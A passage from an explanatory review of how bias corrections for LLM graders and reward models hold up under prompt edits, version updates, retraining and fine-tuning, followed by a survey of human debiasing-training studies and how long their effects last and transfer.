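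They tried calibration sets of 20, 50, 100, 500 and 1,000 questions, drawing 100 random sets of each size. Larger sets raised accuracy only slightly, and 100 questions were generally enough for a stable correction. The method estimates only one average per option, so more data soon adds little, as with the straight-line calibration of grader scores.

### Moving the correction somewhere else

Bhatt and Ivanova then fitted each correction on 500 calibration questions in one setting and applied it in another. The two settings differed only in the dataset, the model or the prompt. Different datasets had to have the same type of question, and different models had to come from the same family. A transfer counted as successful if it achieved at least 80% of both the bias reduction and the accuracy gain of a correction fitted in the new setting.

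| What changed | Transfers tested | Successful | Average change in accuracy | Average change in bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 912 | 21.9% | +1.3 points | −2.5 points |
| Model | 1,008 | 10.4% | −0.1 points | +3.0 points |
| Prompt | 624 | 10.4% | 0.0 points | +1.4 points |

The last two columns cover all transfers, successful or not. Bias here is the distance between the model's answer shares and an even split. The success rates alone may exaggerate the problem, because some models gained almost nothing even from their own correction and so had little benefit to keep. But on average, a correction taken from another model or prompt left accuracy unchanged and made the bias slightly worse.

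A correction can take few examples to fit and still fail in a new setting, because adding examples only makes the estimate of the bias in the original setting more precise. Suppose a model's score for "Yes" relative to "No" is 0.7 too low under one prompt and 0.2 too low under another. Adding 0.7 under the second prompt makes the score 0.5 too high, which is a larger error than the original 0.2. In general, reusing a correction makes the bias larger when the bias in the new setting points the other way or is less than half as large as the one the correction was fitted to.

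A grader that answers "A" or "B", or "pass" or "fail", could have this kind of bias, but Bhatt and Ivanova did not test any grading tasks. Length bias and sycophancy may transfer differently. Research on social stereotypes has had better results. Procedures written for gender bias also reduced bias about religion and age, and *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) reports that a debiasing change to a model's weights carried over to variants of the same model.

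### When someone edits the prompt or updates the grader

A grader with fixed weights and a fixed prompt doesn't forget a correction. In practice, developers edit prompts and providers replace models.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared two prompts that asked two graders for the same thing in different words. On ten questions, with 20 runs of each, switching prompts changed the answer a grader usually preferred in 5 of 20 cases. One prompt also included step-by-step instructions, so the prompts differed by a little more than wording.

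The effect of a prompt edit can also depend on the version of the grader. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had 20 models review papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a machine-learning conference. Replacing the standard system prompt with a single line cut the share of papers that Claude Opus 4.6 would accept from 82% to 57%. The same edit changed none of Claude Opus 5.5's 24 ratings.

Changing the model version had a larger effect than changing the prompt. The acceptance rate fell by 52 percentage points between an earlier and a later Opus version on 183 random papers, and by 53 points between two Gemini versions on 60 papers. When Guo told the models that about 30% of submissions are accepted, Opus 4.6 accepted 92% and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%. An acceptance threshold fitted to the older model would therefore be useless for the newer one. The two still ranked papers similarly, with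 a correlation of 0.73 on one set of 57.

Newer graders are not always harsher. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) had 12 models score 977 Portuguese school essays from 0 to 1,000 and compared five pairs of older and newer versions.

| Version change | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
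| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

A school that calibrated Sonnet 4.5 and then switched to Sonnet 4.6 would see a false decline of 133 points in its students' writing scores. Sunkavalli corrected this by fitting a new offset for each version on 100 human-scored essays. The average error fell to 0.1 points, and the error was within 13 points in 95% of simulated deployments.

Refitting an offset takes few labels. Averaged over the graders, the typical error per essay fell from 191 points without calibration to 167 with 10 anchors, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. Most of the remaining error is disagreement about individual essays, which no offset can remove.

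An offset works only if the new version shifts all scores in roughly the same way. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) scored the same machine-learning research proposals with older and newer versions of three open-weight graders, and the change between versions differed from grader to grader.

| Version change | What happened | Recommended action |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | Scores rose by about a third of a standard deviation | Recalibrate |
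| Gemma 3 to 4 | Stricter on weak proposals, more lenient on strong ones | Score everything again |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 93% of proposals got the same score | Don't use the new version |

Recalibrating Gemma with one line for all proposals often failed. In 77% of trials, even a line fitted to 80 proposals explained less than two-thirds of the average change in score. For Qwen, 40 proposals were usually enough to correct the average. But on both models, a single line fitted to all 220 proposals explained less than 8% of the variation in the changes to individual scores. The new Mistral still wrote a different rationale for each proposal, and its lists of defects still separated good proposals from flawed ones, so a developer reading its comments would not have noticed the failure.

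Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 grader calls on a fixed set of proposals before anyone uses a new version of the grader. The audit checks first whether the scores have bunched together, then whether the order has changed, and finally whether the average has moved. They set the thresholds after seeing some of the data, but applied them unchanged to two more pairs of graders. For GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the audit indicated recalibration, which reduced the share of proposals that the two versions placed on different sides of a cut-off from 33% to 19%.

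These studies track severity, meaning how high or low a grader's scores are overall. None of them fits a correction for length bias or sycophancy on one version of a grader and measures how much of the correction's effect remains on the next.

### When the graded model changes

A correction can stop working even if the grader stays the same, because the answers it grades change. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained graders on answers from older, weaker models and tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. Each test pair contained a right and a wrong answer to a math problem, both written by the same model. All the graders were less accurate on the stronger models' answers.

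Part of that drop may only mean that a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot. To isolate the effect of outdated training data, Singh and colleagues trained other graders on the stronger models' answers and compared them with the older graders on the same test. The newer graders were more accurate in every case, by up to 7.6 percentage points, and did about as well as the older ones on weak models' answers. For two of three models, training an old grader further on new answers worked nearly as well as starting again. Nearly all the graders were also less accurate on questions they had not seen in training. These results measure accuracy and don't show whether any particular bias returned.

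When a model trains against a grader, its answers shift towards whatever the grader rewards. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) kept a scoring model fixed, applied a length correction at four strengths, from none to full, and trained a language model against each version. Answers became 35.2% shorter without the correction and 33.6% longer at full strength. The two strengths in between changed length by −4.2% and +12.8%. The full correction had replaced the scoring model's bias towards short answers with a bias towards long ones. A developer could find the right strength only by watching how length changed during training.

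*C-GRPO* (2026) derives an upper bound on the error in a calibrated threshold during training. The bound grows with the square root of the number of training steps since the last calibration, so recalibrating a quarter as often would save three-quarters of the calibration work but double the bound. The derivation relies on simplifying assumptions, and real errors could grow much more slowly.

### Repeated rounds of reward-model training

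When a language model's answers change, many developers collect preferences on the latest answers, retrain the reward model and train the language model again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated four such rounds, each with preferences on 1,000 instructions. A large reward model provided the preferences in place of human annotators, and the reward models being trained were about a hundredth of its size.

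Over-optimisation happens when a language model's reward keeps rising while the quality of its answers stalls or falls. In the experiments, it shrank over successive rounds of reward model training, but the improvement levelled off after about three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Training each new reward model on the data from all rounds worked better than using only the latest 1,000 instructions. It also worked better than using a constant-size sample from all rounds, so the amount of data mattered as well as its variety.

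Wolf and colleagues found it safest to start each round with a fresh language model. When they continued training the previous round's model, it often failed to recover from earlier over-optimisation, even with a better reward model. After correcting a reward model, developers may therefore need to use it to train a fresh language model.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a similar process for chat models in real use. When developers added each new batch of preference data to the training set, reward models improved on that batch, and their performance on older batches stayed stable or rose slightly. Neither study measures length bias, sycophancy or any other specific bias from round to round. Over-optimisation could shrink overall while one bias persisted or another replaced it.

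### After further fine-tuning

Developers may also fine-tune a corrected model for another purpose. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment to a length correction in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*. They found a direction for brevity in the activations of five chat models, using the same difference-of-means method as the reward-model probes, and changed the weights to strengthen it. This reduced the average length of the models' responses from 108 tokens to 61 when they were asked for a brief summary.

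Glass and colleagues next fine-tuned the models on a general set of instructions and answers that was not chosen to reverse the edit. The table shows how much of the shortening remained. Values above 100% mean that answers became even shorter after this fine-tuning.

| Model | Shortening kept after fine-tuning on example answers | Shortening kept after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100% | 95% |
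| Llama 3.1 8B | 118% | 109% |
| Llama 3 8B | 122% | 102% |
| Qwen3 14B | 29% | 113% |
| SOLAR 10.7B | −3% | 96% |
| Average | 73% | 103% |

Three models kept the whole effect and two lost most or all of it, so the average of 73% describes none of them well. Fine-tuning reversed less than 1% of the edit itself in every model, but it made answers longer in some other way. Inspecting the weights would therefore not have shown that the effect was gone, so a developer has to measure the behaviour again.

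Two studies of other kinds of training also found that later training partly undid what a model had learned. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026), a model first learned to prefer harmless answers and then trained on helpful ones. The average margin by which it favoured harmless answers fell by 23.6%, but it still favoured them more often than not. *Debiasing isn't enough!* (2022) found that debiased language models gradually relearned social biases from the data used to fine-tune them for specific tasks.

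All three studies examine language models that write or classify text. None tests whether a corrected length bias returns when a reward model is fine-tuned on new preference data. It plausibly could, because new preference data usually favour longer answers slightly.

### Detecting that a correction has expired

The easiest check is to have the current grader rescore the same anchors from time to time. The answers and their human scores stay fixed, so if the gap between the grader's scores and the human scores changes, the grader or its prompt must have changed. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses this check to tell whether lower scores on a dashboard come from a changed grader or a worse product.

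Checking repeatedly creates a statistical problem. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate will eventually raise a false alarm if someone runs it after every new score. Li found that this common practice raised one on 75% of simulated streams in which nothing had changed. The proposed alternative works like a series of bets that the grader has changed:

$$W_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\left(1 + \lambda_i d_i\right)$$

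*W* is the bettor's money, starting at 1. Each *d*<sub>i</sub> is the difference between the latest gap and the original average gap, and λ<sub>i</sub> is a stake chosen from earlier results. If the grader hasn't changed, the money doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however often anyone checks. Five scoring criteria with bets in both directions make ten series of bets, so the total risk of a false alarm is at most 10%.

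Li tested this on a real change from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which moved average scores by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 anchors and one re-scored after every fifth item, the method detected the change in 60 of 60 runs on chatbot answers and 50 of 60 on summaries. Detection on the chatbot answers typically took about 500 items, or 100 re-scored anchors. With 50 anchors and one re-scored after every twentieth item, the method detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on chatbot answers and 4 of 60 on summaries.

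When developers know the date of an update, they can score the same anchors with both versions and compare the results. In Sunkavalli's data, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points, took about 100 essays.

To check whether a correction still works on a new model's answers, developers need fresh anchors, which are recent answers that people have just scored. Old anchors can't show this because they include none of the new model's answers. If the correction still works, the average difference between the corrected scores and the human scores on the fresh anchors should be close to zero. Li notes that anchors also need replacing when people's standards change.

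### What the checks cost in labels

Suppose a school system wants to notice if its corrected grader becomes 50 points too harsh or too lenient on Sunkavalli's 1,000-point scale. The calibrated graders were typically off by about 160 points per essay. For an 80% chance of detecting the change, with a 5% risk of a false alarm at each check, the number of fresh essays is

$$n \approx 7.85\left(\frac{160}{50}\right)^2 \approx 80$$

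The table assumes monthly checks and five version updates a year, the number of Opus models that Anthropic released between February and September 2026.

| Task | Human labels each time | Times in the first year | Total labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| First calibration | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Re-score and refit on the same 100 essays after an update | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Score fresh essays | 80 | 12 | 960 |

The first year takes 1,060 labels, 960 of them for monthly monitoring. Quarterly checks would need only 320 labels a year, but an error could go unnoticed for three months. Even if nothing changes, monthly checks have a 46% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a year, so after any alarm the school system should label a second set of 80 essays before refitting. Detecting a 25-point change would take about 320 labels per check.

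Checking for a length bias takes more labels than checking the average, because the school system would have to compare the grader's error on long essays with its error on short ones. Detecting a 50-point difference between two equal groups takes about 320 labels in total. The school system could avoid most of this labeling by keeping a set of machine-written counterfactual pairs and measuring skew on them after every update, which needs no human labels. It could then pay for fresh human scores only when the skew changed, which would show that the length correction needs attention. It would still need occasional fresh essays, since stored pairs, like old anchors, don't show how students write now.

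## How much training does it take to debias people, and how long does it last?

People have systematic biases too, and early attempts to train them away had little success. More recent training has worked better and often takes an hour or less. In some studies, psychologists retested the same people two or three months later, a check that is still rare for corrected reward models.

### A game and a video

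Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, tested whether one training session could reduce six biases that affect intelligence analysts. IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, chose the biases and funded the work. The researchers ran two experiments, each covering three biases, and randomly assigned people to watch a 30-minute video or play a computer game for about an hour.

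The video defined each bias, showed actors committing it and suggested remedies, such as looking for evidence against your first idea. In the first game, players searched for a missing neighbour and made decisions on limited evidence. After each of three levels, the game explained the biases and told players how biased their decisions had been. It then gave them practice questions with immediate feedback.

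This feedback is the closest human equivalent of corrective data, and players got very little of it. They answered five practice questions in the first experiment. In the second, a biased answer led to further questions, up to 16. Unlike a reward model trained on corrective pairs, the players also got an explanation of what they were doing wrong.

Morewedge and colleagues measured bias on scales from 0 to 100, with different questions each time. They followed up after 8 weeks in the first experiment and 12 weeks in the second.

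| Training | People tested right after | People at follow-up | Fall in bias right after | Fall in bias at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, game | 160 | 130 | 46% | 35% |
| First experiment, video | 83 | 66 | 19% | 20% |
| Second experiment, game | 156 | 126 | 32% | 24% |
| Second experiment, video | 82 | 66 | 26% | 19% |

At follow-up, three of the four groups had kept about three-quarters of their improvement. The fourth group, which watched the first video, had improved less but kept all of its gain.

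The next table shows the effect on each bias, measured as the average reduction in bias divided by the standard deviation of people's individual changes. If those changes follow a normal distribution, a value of 1 means about 84% of people became less biased. Each cell gives the effect right after training, then at follow-up.

| Bias | Meaning | Game | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias blind spot | Thinking you are less biased than your peers | 0.98 → 0.89 | 0.49 → 0.49 |
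| Fundamental attribution error | Explaining behaviour by character and overlooking the situation | 1.12 → 0.72 | 0.38 → 0.52 |
| Confirmation bias | Seeking and interpreting evidence to fit what you already believe | 1.09 → 0.58 | 0.38 → 0.26 |
| Anchoring | Relying too much on the first number you consider | 0.70 → 0.63 | 0.80 → 0.66 |
| Social projection | Assuming that other people think and feel as you do | 1.11 → 0.54 | 0.49 → 0.14 |
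| Representativeness | Judging how likely something is by how typical it seems | 1.51 → 1.05 | 1.80 → 1.09 |

The video was better than the game at teaching people to recognise biases, but worse at teaching them to avoid those biases. In the first experiment, viewers' scores for recognising and telling apart the biases rose from 35 to 69 out of 100, while players' scores rose from 36 to 59. Eight weeks later, the two groups scored about the same, at 51 and 48.

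Neither experiment had an untrained group, so some of the improvement could come from taking a similar test more than once. Repeated testing can't explain the difference between the game and the video, because both groups took the same tests. The game's advantage at follow-up was about 15 percentage points in the first experiment but only four in the second, where it was not quite statistically significant.

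### Learning by watching someone else

*Decision Making Can Be Improved Through Observational Learning* (Yoon, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2020) divided 277 people among four groups. One played the second game, one watched the second video, one watched someone else play, and an untrained group took a five-minute break between two tests. Each observer saw a live copy of one player's screen and heard the same sound, but couldn't communicate with the player.

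Watching someone else play reduced the biases more than taking the tests twice without training. The observers got no feedback on their own answers, but seeing another person make mistakes and learn about them was enough to improve their judgement. Everyone took the second test in the same three-hour session, so the experiment doesn't show how long the improvement lasts.

In two shorter experiments, Yoon and colleagues spent a few minutes teaching people a single rule, which was to average their own estimate with an adviser's. Watching someone else helped people learn this rule too. People took the most advice when they both watched someone and received an explanation.

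### Three explained problems

Boissin, Caparos and colleagues (2022), in *Debiasing System 1*, used even less training. They gave 101 people problems like this one: A study contains 996 businessmen and 4 firemen. A person drawn at random from it is brave. Is that person more likely to be a businessman or a fireman? Many people say fireman because the description fits, although there are 249 businessmen for every fireman.

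The trained group tried three such problems. After each one, they read the correct answer, the usual wrong answer and a short explanation of why it is wrong. The untrained group tried the same three problems without the explanations. The whole study, including tests before and after, took about 15 minutes.

People answered each test problem twice. The first time, they had three seconds and also had to remember a pattern of crosses, which left little capacity for reasoning. The second time, they had no time limit. With unlimited time, the trained group's accuracy rose from 54% to 86%, and the untrained group's from 60% to 70%. On the quick answers, the trained group's accuracy rose from 27% to 75%, and the untrained group's from 40% to 46%. Most people who improved had therefore come to get the right answer on first impression, rather than just stopping to correct a wrong one.

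A second study tested another classic error, judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. People read about someone who had studied robotics and liked AI, then chose whether this person was more likely to be a cashier or both a cashier and a computer hacker. Being a cashier must be at least as likely, because every cashier who hacks computers is also a cashier. With unlimited time, accuracy rose from 5% to 63% after three problems with explanations, compared with a rise from 10% to 14% without explanations.

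Two months later, Boissin and colleagues invited the trained groups back to solve new problems. The table covers the people who returned, 34 of 50 in the first study and 41 of 46 in the second.

| Problem | Answer | Before training | Right after | Two months later | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Businessmen and firemen | Quick | 28% | 77% | 59% | 63% |
| Businessmen and firemen | Unlimited time | 53% | 87% | 81% | 81% |
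| Cashier and hacker | Quick | 14% | 63% | 43% | 59% |
| Cashier and hacker | Unlimited time | 5% | 63% | 34% | 51% |

After two months, trained people kept between half and four-fifths of their gains. The untrained groups did not take the later test, so the effect of repetition over two months is unknown. Within the original session, repetition alone raised accuracy with unlimited time by 11 points in the first study and 4 in the second. At the later test, the trained groups were still 28 and 30 points above their starting levels.

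### An hour of training before months of forecasting

Forecasting tournaments are a harder test because the questions are about real events whose outcomes nobody knows yet. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) analysed four tournaments held between 2011 and 2015. Each offered volunteers 100 to 150 questions, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date.

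Chang and colleagues randomly assigned forecasters to receive training or not. The training changed from year to year but was always designed to take an hour or less. It taught people to find similar past events and check how often the outcome in question had occurred, to average independent pieces of evidence, to update forecasts as news came in, and to watch for common biases.

They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast and the outcome for each possible answer. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance to something that then happens scores 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. Always answering 50% to yes-or-no questions gives 0.5.

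Over the four years, trained forecasters' average scores were 10%, 12%, 6% and 7% better than untrained forecasters' scores. Most of the tournaments lasted about nine months, and the trained group was still ahead at the end of each one. In the fourth year, trained forecasters also had a checklist of the principles to use when they explained a forecast, which regularly reminded them of the training.

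The analysis excluded anyone who attempted 30 questions or fewer. If training affected who kept forecasting, the remaining trained and untrained groups might no longer be comparable, even though people were assigned to them at random.

### More sessions and longer sessions

Three of these studies and one other give some evidence on whether more training helps. The clearest evidence comes from the retest on businessmen and firemen, in which Boissin and colleagues repeated the three explanations. The second session restored the accuracy people had lost over two months but didn't raise it above its earlier level. Accuracy on quick answers was 76% after the first session, fell to 59%, and returned to 76% after the second. With unlimited time, accuracy was 87% after the first session and 85% after the second.

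 The few people whom the first session had not helped still mostly gave wrong answers after the second.

The second and third forecasting tournaments allow a rougher comparison. Some forecasters returned from an earlier year and stayed in the same group, so those in the trained group had the training again. The table shows average Brier scores.

| Tournament | Forecasters | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
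| Second year | New | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Second year | Returning | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Third year | New | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Third year | Returning | 0.36 | 0.33 |

Returning trained forecasters did slightly better than new ones in the second year and slightly worse in the third, so repeating the course made no consistent difference. Training appears to have helped returning forecasters more than new ones in the third year, mainly because the untrained returning forecasters did badly. The comparison is rough because forecasters chose whether to return.

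Chang and colleagues also found that, in the first three years, people who made more forecasts per question were more accurate. They interpret this as an effect of focused practice. But people who frequently update a forecast also use more recent news, which would improve their scores even if their judgement stayed the same.

In the first experiment by Morewedge and colleagues, half the players stopped after the first of the game's three rounds. Their bias fell about as much as that of people who finished, both right after training and eight weeks later. But with only about 80 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference smaller than about 0.45 standard deviations. Dunbar and colleagues (2017) found an advantage for longer and repeated play in two studies of a game about cognitive biases. Extra training can therefore help, but the first session seems to provide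 most of the benefit. A later session may be most useful for restoring gains that have faded.

### Effects that disappeared within days

In *Reducing Implicit Racial Preferences*, Lai, Skinner and colleagues (2016) found much shorter-lived effects. They tested nine short exercises that had reduced implicit racial preferences in an earlier comparison. More than 6,300 students took part in two studies, and the larger study covered 17 American universities.

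Lai and colleagues measured the preferences with the Implicit Association Test (IAT), in which people sort faces and words as fast as they can using two keys. In one round, White faces share a key with good words and Black faces share a key with bad words. Another round reverses the pairings. A positive score means someone is faster with the first pairing, and zero means they are equally fast with both.

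In one exercise, people read a vivid story in which a White man attacks them and a Black man saves them. In another, people practised a version of the test that paired admired Black people, such as Oprah Winfrey, with good words, and infamous White people with bad ones. A third gave people a plan to repeat silently: "If I see a Black face, then I will respond by thinking 'good.'" A fourth told people how to fake their scores by slowing down in one round and speeding up in the other.

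The table shows average scores in the larger study. People took the last test about two days after the exercise, on average.

| Exercise | Before | Right after | Days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Vivid story | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| Practice with famous people | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| If-then plan | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Faking instructions | 0.55 | −0.16 | 0.46 |

Across both studies, the nine exercises reduced the preference by an average of 0.42 standard deviations right away and 0.05 at follow-up, compared with no exercise. The if-then plan came closest to a lasting effect, at 0.12, but Lai and colleagues think this is probably a false positive because they ran so many tests. People who returned sooner showed no more benefit than people who returned later, which suggests that the effects were gone within about a day.

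The average score of the group that did no exercise fell by 17% between the first and last tests, probably because people had become used to the test. The average score of the group that read the vivid story fell by 26%. Without the untrained group for comparison, a researcher might have reported that the story produced a substantial reduction that lasted for days.

Longer training doesn't guarantee a lasting effect. Lai and colleagues describe an hour-long programme that combined many of the same methods and appeared to reduce implicit preferences for 12 weeks, but larger replications did not confirm the result. More intensive experiences look more promising. In one programme, sixth-graders spent six months learning about the music and culture of Cape Verde, and their bias against dark skin was still lower up to two years later.

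The effects of training about reasoning can fade too. *Training anchoring and representativeness bias mitigation* (2016) compared a digital game with a slideshow. Both reduced anchoring and representativeness bias immediately, but the effects had decayed when people were tested again four weeks later. Morewedge and colleagues still found improvements on the same two biases after 12 weeks, so the type of bias can't fully explain whether the effects last.

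### Why some effects last

One possible explanation is that people remember a rule better than a changed association. Boissin and colleagues taught rules that people could state and apply to new examples, such as checking how many people are in each group. Lai and colleagues mostly tested exercises meant to change how people felt about faces, without giving them a principle to use later. In the forecasting tournaments, the principle most clearly linked to accuracy was also a concrete rule, to look at how similar events had turned out.

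The evidence for this explanation is mixed. In the second experiment by Morewedge and colleagues, the effect on representativeness, where rules of logic and statistics apply, lasted better than the effect on social projection. But the game's effects on anchoring and the bias blind spot lasted best, with about 90% remaining at follow-up, and no rule gives the right answer for either of those biases. The faking instructions gave people a clear rule, yet their effect disappeared.

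People may also need a reason to apply what they have learned. The faking instructions were for one test, and nobody asked people to fake the next one. Several of the other exercises ended by telling people to keep a story or a thought in mind during the test that followed, but people got no such reminder before the later test. Lai and colleagues suggest that a reminder at that point might bring the effect back, though they did not test this. A language model doesn't have this problem if the instruction stays in its prompt. Raj and colleagues had models revise their answers using procedures from prejudice research, and gave them the procedure again for every answer.

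The type of test could also matter. To measure the bias blind spot, Morewedge and colleagues asked people how biased they were compared with their peers. Anyone who remembered the training would know which answer counted as unbiased, so part of the lasting effect may be memory of what the researchers wanted to hear. That is less likely with forecasts, which Chang and colleagues scored against real events. The IAT uses reaction times, which are harder to adjust deliberately without instructions. But the need to answer quickly doesn't by itself explain why the effects on IAT scores vanished, since people in Boissin and colleagues' studies kept about 60% of their gains on answers given within a few seconds.

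The IAT is also a noisy measure. In the larger study, people's scores before the exercise and at follow-up correlated at only 0.25. This noise makes small effects harder to detect, but it can't explain why the effects disappeared, because the same test easily detected them right after the exercises.

Drop-out is another possible explanation, because people who benefited from training might be more willing to come back. In the larger study by Lai and colleagues, 92% of people returned, compared with about 81% in Morewedge and colleagues' experiments and 68% and 89% in Boissin and colleagues'. These differences in return rates are too small to explain the results. If everyone who missed the eight-week test in the first game experiment had gone back to their original level of bias, the average reduction would still have been about 28%, compared with the 35% measured among those who returned.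 The people who returned in Boissin and colleagues' studies were also typical of everyone trained. In the first study, 56% of those who returned had improved after the original session, compared with 58% of the whole trained group. In the second, the figures were 63% and 65%.

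## Does debiasing training help people with problems they did not practise?

In most studies of debiasing training, people practise on one set of problems, take a test with similar ones, and know that someone is measuring their judgement. Decisions at work rarely look like practice problems, and nobody warns people that a bias may be involved. Training transfers if it also improves judgement in these less familiar situations. For decades, many psychologists doubted that debiasing training transfers.

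### Why psychologists expected little transfer

Daniel Kahneman, one of the founders of research on cognitive biases, thought that training could at best teach people to stop and reason when something signals a likely mistake. In a 2018 interview quoted in *Training to reduce cognitive bias may improve decision making after all* (Sellier, Morewedge and Scopelliti, 2024), he objected that "the world doesn't provide cues" and that in the heat of argument "the rules go out the window". His book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* gives his reasoning. Intuition works automatically, and there may be no sign to alert slower, deliberate thinking that an intuitive answer is wrong. Checking every intuition would take too much effort.

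Milkman, Chugh and Bazerman (2009), in *How Can Decision Making Be Improved?*, support their doubts with a 1982 review by Fischhoff of four remedies: warning people about a bias, telling them which way it leans, giving them some feedback, and coaching them over an extended period. The first three achieved very little, and even coaching, with intensive, personal feedback, produced only moderate improvements.

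Many of the remedies Milkman and colleagues preferred change how people make a decision, so nobody has to remember a lesson. For example, graduate admissions officers fail to allow for lenient grading at some colleges, but a formula that compares each applicant's grades with the college average does so automatically. The researchers did see promise in teaching people to see the common principle behind several unrelated tasks. People who learned to do this did better on a new task that relied on the same principle.

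Arkes warned in 1991 that training that makes people distrust mental shortcuts could make their decisions worse, because those shortcuts are often useful. This would be a human form of overcorrection.

### Teaching a statistical rule

Some early evidence was more encouraging. Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986), in *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, taught people the law of large numbers, the rule that a large sample is a more reliable guide than a small one. For example, a footballer's record over three seasons is better evidence of skill than three good matches. Fong and colleagues argued that people already have an intuitive version of the rule that isn't tied to any subject, so teaching it should help with all kinds of problems. Brief laboratory sessions made people reason statistically more often and better.

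In 1991, Fong and Nisbett tested how long such an effect lasts. Students learned the rule through examples from one subject, then solved problems from that subject and a new one, either immediately or two weeks later. Immediately after training, they applied the rule about equally well to both subjects. After two weeks, performance had declined on the new subject but not on the practised one, although trained students still did better on the new subject than untrained students. A test given right after training can therefore make transfer look more durable than it is.

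Ploger and Wilson (1991), in *Statistical Reasoning*, accepted that the improvement was statistically significant but noted that most college students still did not apply the rule after training. Both sides can be right, because training could, for example, raise the share of students who use a rule from 20% to 40% on both practised and new subjects. Transfer would then be complete, but most students would still get the problems wrong.

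Years of education may help more. In *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett found large effects from training in psychology and medicine. The review *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* reports that undergraduates' statistical reasoning improved more between the first and last years in the social sciences than in the humanities or natural sciences. But students choose their own subjects, which may explain some of these differences, and a degree takes thousands of hours.

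### An unannounced business case

None of this directly answers Kahneman's objection about cues. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) tested that objection in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* by hiding the connection between the training and the test.

The training was the game about a missing neighbour that Morewedge and colleagues had already found effective in the laboratory. Eight of the game's decisions can lead players into confirmation bias, and the practice problems teach them to look for evidence against an idea. In one type of problem, a cake made with honey, margarine and brown flour turns out well, and the player has to find out whether the honey was responsible. The best test is to bake the cake again without honey, keeping everything else the same.

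The test was a business case about a motor-racing team, which the students solved in a regular class. Each student had to decide whether the team should race and risk an expensive engine failure, or withdraw at a certain, significant cost. The story and the possible winnings favour racing. One chart shows the temperatures at which engines have failed, with no clear pattern, and a second shows the temperatures of races without a failure. Only by combining the two can students see that an engine is almost certain to fail in the cold on race day. The case is a disguised version of the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986.

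The students were in three graduate programmes at HEC Paris, a business school. The school offered all 318 of them free training in managerial decision-making, and 316 signed up for one of the sessions, held over 20 days. The case was not on the syllabus, and different staff ran it. Because of the timetable, some students played the game before they saw the case and others afterwards. Sellier and colleagues left out 26 students who might have already known the case. Of the remaining 290, 182 had played the game before the case and 108 had not.

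Among the untrained students, 72.2% made the worse choice, which was to race, compared with 58.8% of the trained students. The difference is 13 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 25. Trained students were thus 19% less likely to race, as the journal's current abstract of *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* states. Older copies of the paper give 29%, which doesn't match the shares they report, and the 2024 article repeats the 29% figure.

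### Could the better students have trained first?

The students chose their own training sessions, so those who played early may have been better decision-makers to begin with. They scored slightly higher on a three-question test of resisting a tempting wrong answer (2.44 against 2.18), although the game itself could have caused that. The effect remained statistically significant after adjusting for this score, university grades, work experience, gender and English proficiency. In a smaller group with admission test scores, it remained significant after adjusting for those as well.

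Sellier and colleagues also compared students who played shortly before the case (trained) with students who played shortly after it (untrained), since these groups should be more alike. Among the 94 students who played within three days of the case, 48.0% of the trained students chose to race, against 72.7% of the untrained. Within one day, the shares were 50.0% and 85.7%, but the second figure comes from only 14 students. The difference grew as the time window narrowed, whereas a selection effect should have shrunk.

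These comparisons make selection less likely, but they also raise a question about how long the effect lasted. Sellier and colleagues found no significant difference between students who had trained up to 11 days before the case and those who had trained at least 43 days before it. Their published percentages allow a finer division:

| When students played the game | Students | Chose to race |
|---|---|---|
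| Up to 3 days before the case | 50 | 48% |
| 4 to 11 days before | 75 | 63% |
| 43 to 52 days before | 57 | 63% |
| After the case, or never | 108 | 72% |

Most of the evidence for transfer comes from the 50 students who had just played. The other trained students chose to race nine percentage points less often than the untrained ones, with a margin of error of about 12 points, so the training may have had no effect on them. The apparent decline after three days could also be due to chance, because its margin of error is about 16 points.

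The students in the third row are also harder to compare with anyone else. The sessions ran for only 20 days, so any class that took the case 43 days or more after training did so after all the sessions had ended. The only untrained students in such a class were those who had missed their session, so most of the untrained students must have come from other classes. The adjustments did not account for degree programme.

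### What the written reasons show

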